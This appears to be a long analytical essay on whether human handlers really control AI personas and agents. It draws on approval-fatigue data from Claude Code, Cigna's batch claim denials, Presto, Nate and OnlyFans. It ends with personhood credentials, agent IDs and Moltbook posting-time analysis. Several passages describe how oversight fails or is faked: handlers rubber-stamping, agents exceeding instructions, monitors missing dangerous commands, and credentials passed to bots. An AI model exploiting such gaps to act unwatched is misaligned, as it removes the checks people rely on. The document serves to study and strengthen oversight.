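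Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people performed badly. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own code might catch more. But a handler protecting a stranger on a livestream also has little of her own at risk, unless the operator holds her accountable. If Lili answers every 40 seconds, her handler reaches the fiftieth approval after 33 minutes.

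A handler's failing attention shows in how long she spends on each answer. At 250 words a minute, a 60-word answer takes more than 14 seconds to read, so if she accepts it in a second and a half, she isn't reading it. Slow acceptance is only weak evidence that she is paying attention. Participants in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues took longer to decide that a display contained no target when their minds were wandering, so a handler who takes ten seconds over a short answer may be thinking about something else.

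### Skill fades

The evidence that oversight erodes skill is thinner. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Some participants described staying active in an interaction without really thinking about its content. These are self-reports, so they can't show how fast a skill declines.

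The risk that human supervisors lose their skill is still easy to see with a live persona. A former saleswoman who used to answer forty questions a day about skin cream now answers none, but she still needs to know the product to recognise a bad draft and to replace Lili when the model fails. The loss shows most clearly during a takeover, when she hesitates, answers only in generalities or reads out whatever the model suggests next. An operator that rarely has takeovers may not discover this until it needs one.

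### More sessions, fewer seconds

A handler who rejects almost nothing looks underused, and an operator can save money by giving her more work. Each increase seems safe because the previous one caused no visible trouble. Her workload can grow this way until she stops reading what she approves, even if nobody intends that.

Users of coding agents choose to make a similar change. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. He has openly handed routine approvals to software. A handler can't do that if her operator must legally have a human approve each answer, so she can keep up only by approving faster. Soundboard call centres had the same incentive, since the equipment paid for itself only if agents handled several calls at once.

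Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly rubber-stamped claim denials. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former employee said that 50 took only 10 seconds.

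Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average speed. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken her more than 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

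One claim she denied was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. He appealed, lost, and appealed again to an outside reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Few patients go that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. By July 2023 it faced a class action in California over the practice, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023).

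Cigna's PXDX system used a list rather than a language model, and its doctors don't seem to have started with careful review and become less careful over time. A former Cigna executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. So an operator can rubber-stamp from the start if it can't afford enough reviewers.

One sign of this stage is that a handler approved more items than anybody could read in her shift. An outsider can check this by multiplying the number of items by the shortest time needed to read one and comparing the result with the length of the shift. Batch approval and monthly speed rankings, which Cigna also had, are further signs, and an outsider can ask about both before looking at any answers.

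### The human who takes the blame

By now the handler has almost no influence over what the persona says, but she is still useful to the operator because she can take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because blame falls on the nearest human, who had only limited control.

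One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that people who focused on them overlooked how the automation had shaped the situation, including by leaving pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

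Elish doesn't claim that the nearest human is always innocent, and the arrangement can work this way without companies planning it. Lili's operator might sincerely believe that the handler was reading every answer. But the operator is using her as a crumple zone if it responds to a mistake by retraining or dismissing her without asking how many answers she had to approve that hour.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He thinks the evidence indicates that people can't do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make it acceptable to adopt a flawed algorithm without fixing it, and they let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the overseer.

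PXDX fits this argument well, although Cigna is a private company. A doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgement. If Cigna had told regulators that software alone was rejecting the claims, it would have had trouble meeting the legal duty to review them.

A weak human check can be worse than none if it encourages the operator to take more risks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Suppose Lili's handler catches the same share of dangerous claims. If having a handler persuades the operator to let Lili answer medical questions, and this raises the number of dangerous claims by more than about 16 per cent, viewers will hear more of them than they would have without a handler.

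Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A platform or regulator could reasonably ask an operator for evidence that its human handlers catch errors before treating them as a safeguard, though requiring public approval for every shopping host would be excessive.

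### Can fewer interventions mean more control?

The best reply to this pessimism is that approving everything was always a poor way to exercise control. A person has more control if they ignore a hundred trivial matters and stop the one that is important than if they approve a hundred requests by reflex.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have kept oversight but moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

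People also review decisions more carefully when they seem to matter. Anthropic reports that the same users who rejected 3 per cent of permission prompts rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan gives the user more choice about what happens next than a single command, which is often a detail.

However, users don't always interrupt because they've caught an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also don't show how many mistakes users let through. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

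If people approve fewer actions, something else has to catch the routine mistakes. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier, much smaller test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

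The comparison with live personas is limited because their actions are harder to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. A programmer who interrupts late can usually undo the damage. Nearly everything Lili does is irreversible, because a sentence can't be taken back once viewers have heard it.

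An operator can still apply the idea by having the handler decide before the stream what Lili may say about pregnancy, allergies and refunds, much as a programmer approves a plan. During the stream, software could hold back any answer on those subjects until she accepts it and let the rest go out. She would then have perhaps ten answers an hour to review instead of ninety, few enough for her approval to be a real decision. This wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires a human to control the persona throughout, and a risky answer would go out unreviewed whenever the software failed to recognise it.

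### Remedies and what they cost

Few of the usual remedies for rubber-stamping have good evidence behind them, and some can make it worse.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer approvals | Users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of single commands | Nobody sees the risky answers that the software misses |
| Extra work for each rejection | People accepted more wrong suggestions | Handler's time, and more errors |
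| Judging before seeing the draft | Less over-reliance | Several seconds per answer |
| Known errors mixed into the work | People found more rare targets, if these resembled the known ones | Extra items, and sometimes more false alarms |
| Minimum time per item | Didn't remove the prevalence effect | Silence before every answer |
| Rotation | Not measured directly | More trained staff |
| Pay not tied to throughput | Not measured; accuracy bonuses had no consistent effect | Fewer answers per shift |

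Requiring a handler to justify every rejection is probably a bad idea. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag the error. A written reason isn't the same as a corrected figure, but it also makes rejecting harder than accepting. Lili's handler should be able to reject a draft with one click. If the operator wants reasons, it could ask for them on a random sample of acceptances too.

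A better way to make people think is to have them decide before they see the machine's suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. Lili's handler could read the viewer's question and choose "safe to answer", "refer to a doctor" or "don't know" before the draft appears. This is too slow to do for every question but feasible for medical ones. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. A link to the relevant line of the leaflet would therefore help the handler more than a paragraph on why the draft is right.

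Planting known errors has the best experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues mixed 50 displays with a known target into 250 ordinary ones, where a target appeared 10 per cent of the time. Participants found more of the ordinary targets, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the known ones, so planted mistakes about refunds won't prepare a handler for a false claim about pregnancy. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, catch trials did no better than having two people screen every image, though a second reader doubles the wage bill.

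The operator should choose carefully which drafts the handler gets feedback on. Jones and colleagues found that people needed feedback to recognise a bad adviser, but Caruso and colleagues found a stronger prevalence effect when people got feedback after every item. These results are compatible because, if 499 answers in 500 are fine, a handler who gets constant feedback mainly learns to expect nothing wrong. Epping and colleagues avoided this in a field experiment with 290 people who labelled medical images. Only a fifth of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell, but when half of the images with feedback did, people missed fewer cancerous cells, though they raised more false alarms. An operator could likewise give feedback on an even mixture of good and bad drafts.

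A minimum time per answer does little to improve attention. Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly, but this did not fix the prevalence effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their resulting errors larger. A minimum time is more useful as a limit on the workload managers can set. With a minimum of 30 seconds per claim, a Cigna doctor working 320 hours in two months could have denied at most 38,400 claims, less than a third of the highest total.

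*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotation, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for handlers. As a rough guide, the decline over 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment suggests switching tasks about every half hour at Lili's pace. A handler who spends some of her shifts answering viewers herself also keeps the knowledge she needs to take over.

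*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the person who oversees an AI shouldn't benefit when its output is approved. A handler on commission does benefit. Paying her for accuracy instead may not help, since bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. They did find that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a sceptical handler costs no more to hire.

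An operator on a small budget should probably start by requiring approval only on subjects where mistakes do harm, making rejection easy and abolishing speed targets. Planting known errors to test the handler is worth doing next, but if the handler accepts one, the software must block it before Lili says it to the audience.

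## Customer-service bots and paid chat with people behind them

Rubber-stamping lets an operator claim more human control than it has. Some companies have done the opposite, hiding their human workers so that investors would think software was doing the work. Others sell conversations with a particular person but use hired staff or a model in that person's place. The best evidence of who did the work has usually come from the companies' internal records, which an inspector can request.

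### Presto's drive-through voice

Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant technology company, sold a synthetic voice that took orders at drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the claim was false.

According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto's software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. In the version that Presto introduced in September 2022, workers entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 per cent of orders.

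Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that somebody in the Philippines had entered from start to finish still counted as "non-intervention". An operator could make Lili's override rate meaningless in the same way by leaving out an outside contractor's changes. Anyone who receives such a rate should ask whose actions it includes.

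Presto's executives knew about the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said they did this for over 70 per cent of orders. In December it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants with the newer version, and that in most of the others it was 100 per cent.

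The SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again but, after considering its finances and cooperation, didn't fine it. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then a venture capital group had bought its assets, and the business continued as Presto Phoenix (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

The voice system at Presto's largest customer ran on another company's technology. The SEC found that Presto did not understand in detail how much human work went into it, and had published the supplier's performance figures without verifying them. An operator that rents its persona from a vendor can easily know as little, so it should have a contractual right to see the vendor's staffing records.

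Presto's workers had some control, since they decided what went into the order. But if they had only the text, they couldn't have known when the software had misheard the customer.

### Nate's shopping app

Nate sold an app that promised to complete a purchase at any online shop with one tap. The app wasn't a live persona, but the operator of one could use Nate's methods to mislead an inspector.

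In February 2020 a prospective investor asked Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC (2025) alleges in a civil complaint that people were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

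Prosecutors also charged Saniger with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre while raising more than $40 million. He allegedly restricted access to Nate's internal dashboard, which displayed the automation rate, and called the data a trade secret. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a court has yet to test these claims.

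An employee of one fund successfully bought something through the app before the fund invested. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete investors' orders promptly. An operator that falsely claims to have a handler could similarly put an attentive performer behind Lili whenever it recognises the inspector. A test purchase or call is therefore weak evidence unless the operator can't tell it from an ordinary one.

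Delays were harder to hide. Saniger had told an investor that orders took ten seconds on average. In 2022, The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors*, the first article to cast public doubt on Nate, cited insiders who said orders sometimes went through hours after the customer clicked.

A deadly tropical storm struck the Philippines in October 2021, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. The indictment, which PhilSTAR Life quotes, describes a backlog of purchases and a new call centre in Romania to serve as a backup. A storm hitting a call centre wouldn't normally cause a backlog of automated purchases.

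An inspector can apply the same reasoning to a claim of human control. Suppose a power cut closes the office where Lili's handlers work, but Lili answers as many questions as usual that afternoon. Unless the operator had a second team elsewhere, nobody was approving her answers.

The share of work done by humans can also change quickly. According to the SEC, Nate began using simple bots for a significant portion of purchases in the autumn of 2021, months after the message about an automation rate of zero. An inspector should ask for figures by month and by software version.

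### Chatters on OnlyFans

On OnlyFans, subscribers pay creators, many of them pornographic performers, for pictures, videos and private messages. The site has more than 4.6 million creators and keeps 20 per cent of what subscribers pay, according to a BBC investigation that MyJoyOnline republished. Many creators use management agencies, which commonly take half their earnings. Some agencies hire "chatters" to write to subscribers in the creator's name. A worker in Pakistan told Vice that chatters work eight-hour shifts and cover three or four creators' inboxes at a time.

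A chatter who writes her own messages controls the conversation as fully as a motion-capture performer does, but the subscriber has paid to talk to somebody else. A rule that only requires "a human" would permit this, so a rule meant to protect authenticity has to specify which human must be in control.

Some agencies have replaced the chatters with AI. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024) found agencies using AI for sexual conversations without telling subscribers. One of them, NEO Agency, managed about 70 creators and used a chatbot called FlirtFlow for half of them, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators*. An Australian company, Botly, sells software that drafts replies, which a human approves by sending.

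Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, warns that personalised replies and voice notes make it increasingly hard to tell a person from a chatbot, so hearing a voice may no longer be enough for a suspicious subscriber to confirm that a person is replying.

OnlyFans prohibits fully automated chatbots and requires AI-generated content to carry a label and clearly feature the verified creator, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. The "fully automated" wording seems to permit a tool like Botly's, even if the human sends every draft without reading it.

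OnlyFans is more relaxed about human chatters. Latin Times' *OnlyFans Defrauded Subscribers With Professionals Impersonating Creators to 'Sext' Fans* reports that, according to a spokesperson, creators may work with agencies, and these have no affiliation with OnlyFans. Yet OnlyFans told Ofcom, the British regulator, that when somebody breaks its rules in direct messages, "we determine who is behind the messages". This may only mean that the company can identify the account holder. If six chatters share an account, knowing the account holder doesn't reveal which of them wrote a message, or whether any of them did.

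### What the lawsuits have settled

In July 2024, subscribers filed a lawsuit in California against OnlyFans and several agencies. They argued that OnlyFans must have known about the chatters because of the revenue of certain accounts, the number of messages, the complaints, and logins from many different places.

Much of the dispute has been over where subscribers may sue, because OnlyFans' terms require them to bring claims in the English courts. A federal judge let the Californian subscribers continue their case in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025). Five months later, a judge in Illinois told subscribers in a similar case to bring their claims in England, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025).

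The Californian judge dismissed the case in December 2025 but let the subscribers try again. He also ordered their law firm to pay $10,000, and an outside lawyer it had hired to pay $3,000, because their briefs contained invented citations. According to *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, the outside lawyer had drafted the briefs with ChatGPT and run out of time to check them, and the firm did not fully check the citations either.

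In the latest ruling, on 19 May 2026, the judge permanently dismissed the racketeering and fraud claims and most of the contract claims, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part*. The subscribers can still pursue their claim that the agencies violated their privacy by letting chatters see what videos they had requested or watched. They may also rewrite an unfair competition claim against the agencies and two contract claims against OnlyFans.

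The court ruled that Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, did not cover OnlyFans' own promises of "authentic" connections. Tushnet's blog post *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) explains that the law also didn't block the argument that OnlyFans had promised reasonable care and then ignored simultaneous logins from distant places. But the judge found that the subscribers hadn't adequately described a breach of that promise, and the fraud claim against OnlyFans failed partly because the company had disclosed that creators might use third parties. No court in these cases has decided whether login records prove that an account has chatters.

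Such records would justify questions but would be weak proof by themselves, because a creator who travels or hides her location with privacy software can also seem to log in from several countries.

A large following is weak evidence that someone else answers a creator's messages. One of the Illinois subscribers became suspicious because some creators had hundreds of thousands of fans, which seemed too many for one person to answer. But a creator in the site's top 1 per cent told MEL Magazine that she got "easily over 100 messages a day" and still ran her own account. At a minute each, one person could answer 100 messages in an hour and 40 minutes.

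An inspector should count the replies an account sends each hour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) describes a paid-chat business called Texting Factory, whose operators had to write at least 75 characters per message and aim for more than 150. A person who types 40 words a minute, or about 200 characters, needs 45 seconds to write a 150-character message and could send at most 80 an hour, even without stopping to read anything. An account that sends 400 replies of that length in an hour needs at least five such typists, unless somebody is pasting prepared text or software is writing the replies.

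Texting Factory's operators also worked from a constantly updated file on each customer. A creator who answers her own fans might keep notes too, but she doesn't need to write them for the next shift. The Californian subscribers pointed to an OnlyFans tool for passing notes between shifts.

### Support agents who get suggestions

Many companies keep a human in the conversation and let AI suggest what to type. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this arrangement in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 agents who supported a business software company's users by text chat. The company gave agents the AI tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet.

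Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced and skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. Customers never saw the tool's suggestions, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents followed about 38 per cent of the suggestions on average.

That is far from the 93 per cent of permission prompts that Claude Code's users accepted in Anthropic's first count. How the work is set up may explain part of the difference. A support agent who dislikes a suggestion types her own reply, as she did before the tool arrived, but when Lili's handler rejects a draft, Lili falls silent in front of an audience. An operator that wants its handlers to use their judgement could therefore have them write by default and offer the AI's draft as an aid.

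The 38 per cent doesn't show that agents ignored the right suggestions. Automation bias could still have led them to accept some bad ones.

The study also found that when the tool broke down, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they started using it, which suggests that they had learned from it. This is some evidence against the worry that AI assistance makes people lose their skills. But these agents were still writing many of their own replies, and a handler who only approves replies doesn't get that practice.

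An inspector can also use the 15 per cent figure as a benchmark. If a company's agents handle five times as many conversations as they did before it introduced the AI, suggestions alone are unlikely to explain the increase, and software is probably conducting some of the conversations.

### When the bot hands over

Other companies let the bot talk alone and bring in a person when it fails. According to Presto's fuller figures from December 2023, restaurant staff stepped in on about 15 per cent of orders on average, even with the off-site workers helping. Verdict Foodservice reported that Presto also introduced a "Pure AI" mode without those workers, in which the software passes an order to restaurant staff only when it determines that it can't finish.

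A handoff rate of this kind leaves out failures that the software doesn't detect, such as a wrong burger, and what happens after a request for a human. Suppose a support line takes 1,000 calls, and the persona requests a human in 150 of them. Staff answer 120 of these requests after an average wait of three minutes, and the other 30 callers hang up first. The operator can truthfully report that the persona didn't request a human in 85 per cent of calls, even though one in five of the callers for whom it did never reached anybody.

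To find this out, an inspector needs to know when the persona made each request for help, when a person joined, and whether the caller was still there. If people usually join three minutes after the request, they weren't listening when the trouble started, so the operator can't describe them as monitoring the calls.

Some requests for a human never reach the escalation log because the persona talks the caller out of them. Searching the transcripts for phrases such as "real person" will find many of these requests.

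### Comparing the staff with the work

An operator says a handler controls each call its support persona takes. Its call log shows 600 calls between 10 and 11 a.m., averaging six minutes each, and its roster shows 12 handlers on shift.

Those calls add up to 3,600 minutes of conversation in one hour, so on average 60 calls were open at once, or five per handler. The claim that a handler drives each call is therefore false.

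Twelve handlers couldn't plausibly approve everything the persona says, even if the operator claims they do. If the persona speaks 20 times per call, each handler would have to approve 1,000 of its 12,000 lines an hour. That leaves 3.6 seconds to read and judge each line, with no breaks. Monitoring the calls is no more plausible, because a handler can follow only about two talkative personas at once, so the operator would need 30 people. Twelve handlers could answer requests for help but couldn't control the calls.

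The inspector should repeat the sum for every hour, because a daily average can hide a night shift with nobody on it.

This check can disprove a claim of control but can't confirm one. If the roster had listed 60 people, each call could have had a handler, but as with Cigna's doctors, being real employees wouldn't prove they were in control. They might have been doing other work or accepting everything unread.

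An operator can also easily invent a roster, but payments to workers are harder to fake because they leave traces in bank and tax records. The inspector may have to look beyond the operator's payroll to invoices from call centres and staffing firms, since Presto used contractors abroad and OnlyFans' chatters work for agencies.

Price is another check. Suppose a vendor charges 10 cents for a six-minute call and promises a human on each one. At a wage of just $4 an hour, six minutes of work costs 40 cents, so the vendor loses money unless each person handles at least four calls at once. But a higher price doesn't prove that software is doing the work. Nate charged $1 per purchase, enough for 15 minutes of manual labour at the same wage.

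| Record | Sign that the claimed control is false | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and contractor invoices | Too few paid hours for the conversations | A vendor employs the handlers |
| Shift roster | The persona was live with nobody on shift | Somebody covered the shift at short notice |
| Cost per conversation | The price is lower than the cost of the labour | The vendor is selling at a loss to win customers |
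| Escalation log | People join minutes after a request | The handler was listening, but the caller needed a specialist |
| Output when the office was closed | The persona answered as many people as usual | A backup team took over elsewhere |

A shortage of staff doesn't always mean that software filled the gap. Suppose an agency with 70 creators claims to have human chatters for all of them around the clock. If each chatter covers four inboxes, the agency needs 18 people at any time, or 54 eight-hour shifts a day. If the payroll shows only 27 shifts, or about nine chatters at a time, a chatbot may be running half of the accounts, as at NEO, or half of the inboxes may be going unanswered at any given time. Message times can distinguish the two cases. If all 70 accounts reply within a minute at four in the morning, nine chatters are not writing all of those replies.

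## What records and credentials can prove about who is in control

Payrolls and rosters can show that an operator had too few people on shift, but not what those people did. An operator that claims a handler was controlling Lili at 8:14 p.m., when a viewer asked about pregnancy, needs evidence from that minute. Evidence of identity is the easiest kind to produce, but also the weakest.

### Who holds the account and who is at the desk

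An identity check on the account holder, like Douyin's, doesn't show who is using the account a month later. The holder can share the password, or connect a model to the account and leave it unattended, and the platform's record stays the same.

A repeated face or fingerprint check gives evidence of who was present at the moments it ran. Suppose Lili's console asks for the handler's face every ten minutes. If the handler passes every time, she was probably at the console at six moments in each hour. But if she leaves for five minutes at a random time, she has a 50% chance of not missing a check, and if the checks come at fixed times, she can leave between them without missing any. Passing also doesn't show that she is paying attention, since she could accept every line while watching television.

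Face checks are also getting easier to fake. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that asking somebody to strike a pose on a live video call used to be reasonable evidence of a real person, but AI avatars can increasingly do the same. A fingerprint reader built into the console avoids this problem because it requires physical contact, which generated video can't provide.

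Adler and colleagues propose a different kind of proof, a personhood credential, which certifies that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. Part of this check relies on something offline, such as an in-person visit or a passport. The holder can then show a platform that she has a valid credential using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The platform knows her only by a pseudonym and can't link it to her activity elsewhere, even if it pools its records with the issuer.

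The credential is useful for counting people. In one of the paper's scenarios, an invented company called Likeness Labs sells interactive video avatars to influencers. The company uses credentials to limit how many avatars each person can authorise and to stop banned customers from returning under new names. A platform could likewise require a different handler's credential for each live persona, so an operator with 60 live personas would need 60 people. The limit would be looser if the platform accepted several issuers, since each issuer could give the same person a credential.

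A personhood credential, however, gives the platform less evidence than a face check about who is in control at a particular moment. Adler and colleagues concede that somebody could verify a dating account and then hand it to an AI, and that the site might struggle to notice. They also expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then give the account to a bot, if services don't limit how often each credential can be used. Their main remedy for lent or stolen credentials is to make holders authenticate again from time to time, which is similar to the ten-minute check but with a longer interval.

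### Agents with a human behind them

Other proposals attach a person's identity to the AI itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent carry three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token, which the user signs to state what the agent may do and for how long. A website that receives all three can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted.

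The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give, for example, a calendar app access to their airline bookings. South and colleagues explain that OAuth had to maintain access when the user was absent. A delegation token is therefore very poor evidence of live control and, if anything, suggests that the person who delegated the task isn't doing it herself.

The scheme can also prompt the user to confirm each risky action. Those confirmations would be better evidence, but South and colleagues warn that users tire of frequent prompts, as the testers of Claude Code seem to have done.

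*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. Each ID would have a unique identifier and could link to other information, such as earlier incidents. If an operator ran twenty copies of Lili, an investigator could use the IDs to find the one that gave the bad answer about pregnancy. The proposal addresses several kinds of forgery, including an attacker attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. But if an operator falsely listed "human-controlled" among Lili's attributes, the ID would still be authentic.

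*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives a real example of that risk. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

The same paper suggests tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of "the person controlling the agent", and compares this to a car's licence plate. A plate leads the police to the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving, and the tag could likewise identify someone who was not controlling the agent during the call.

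Companies began selling this kind of proof in 2026. World, the iris-scanning company Sam Altman co-founded, launched AgentKit on 17 March (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World calls the result a "human-backed agent", which The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains as an agent that can prove a unique real person stands behind it without revealing who.

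A guide from Browserbase, which rents web browsers to AI agents, describes a check that doesn't require the person to be present after she registers. She has her iris scanned and registers a cryptographic key in a public registry, both only once. From then on, the agent signs a message with that key before each request. Browserbase's server checks that the message hasn't expired, works out which key signed it and looks the key up in the registry. It does this only when a browser session starts, and the session then counts as verified until it ends.

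World demonstrated AgentKit by selling 500 "Human in the Loop" hats, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Each verified person could get one hat, however many agents they sent. The system counted humans, as World intended, but it did not require a human to be involved while an agent was shopping.

One of World's projects comes closer to proving who is in control. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World is developing tools with two software companies, Okta and Vercel, to check whether a person really authorised particular actions that an AI system takes. Such tools would provide evidence about a single action, not just about an account. The strength of that evidence would depend on which check the company using World's system accepts as enough: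 a selfie, a government document or an iris scan.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents' permissions, treats who an agent acts for and how much authority it has as separate questions. An operator that must prove live control has to answer a third: who is choosing what the agent does now.

### Moltbook, where humans posed as agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, had the opposite problem. It opened on 28 January 2026, and its posts about machine consciousness and a new religion made news around the world, but people questioned whether humans were secretly behind them.

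Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether a post came from an AI or a person. The database also exposed every agent's secret key. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, a stranger could post as any agent, so a valid key proved only that whoever posted had a copy of it.

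The ratio of agents to owners alone doesn't show how much the owners did. Moltbook's agents typically checked the site every four hours or longer. An owner with 88 agents would have had one checking it about every three minutes, which is enough time to approve a post, though the owner couldn't do this day and night.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out from posting times which accounts had human help. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 3.9, 4.1, 4 and 4 hours has a coefficient close to zero. If its owner keeps prompting it and the gaps are 0.1, 12, 0.2 and 3.7 hours, the average is still four hours but the coefficient is above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8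 per cent as human-influenced (above 1), with the rest in between.

However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a human. Li acknowledges that an agent might post irregularly because of its configured personality or an unreliable server. An owner can also write every post and have a timer publish them at regular intervals. Outages distort the measure too, so anyone using it has to remove the gaps they cause first. Adding one 44-hour gap to ten four-hour gaps, for example, gives a coefficient of about 1.5.

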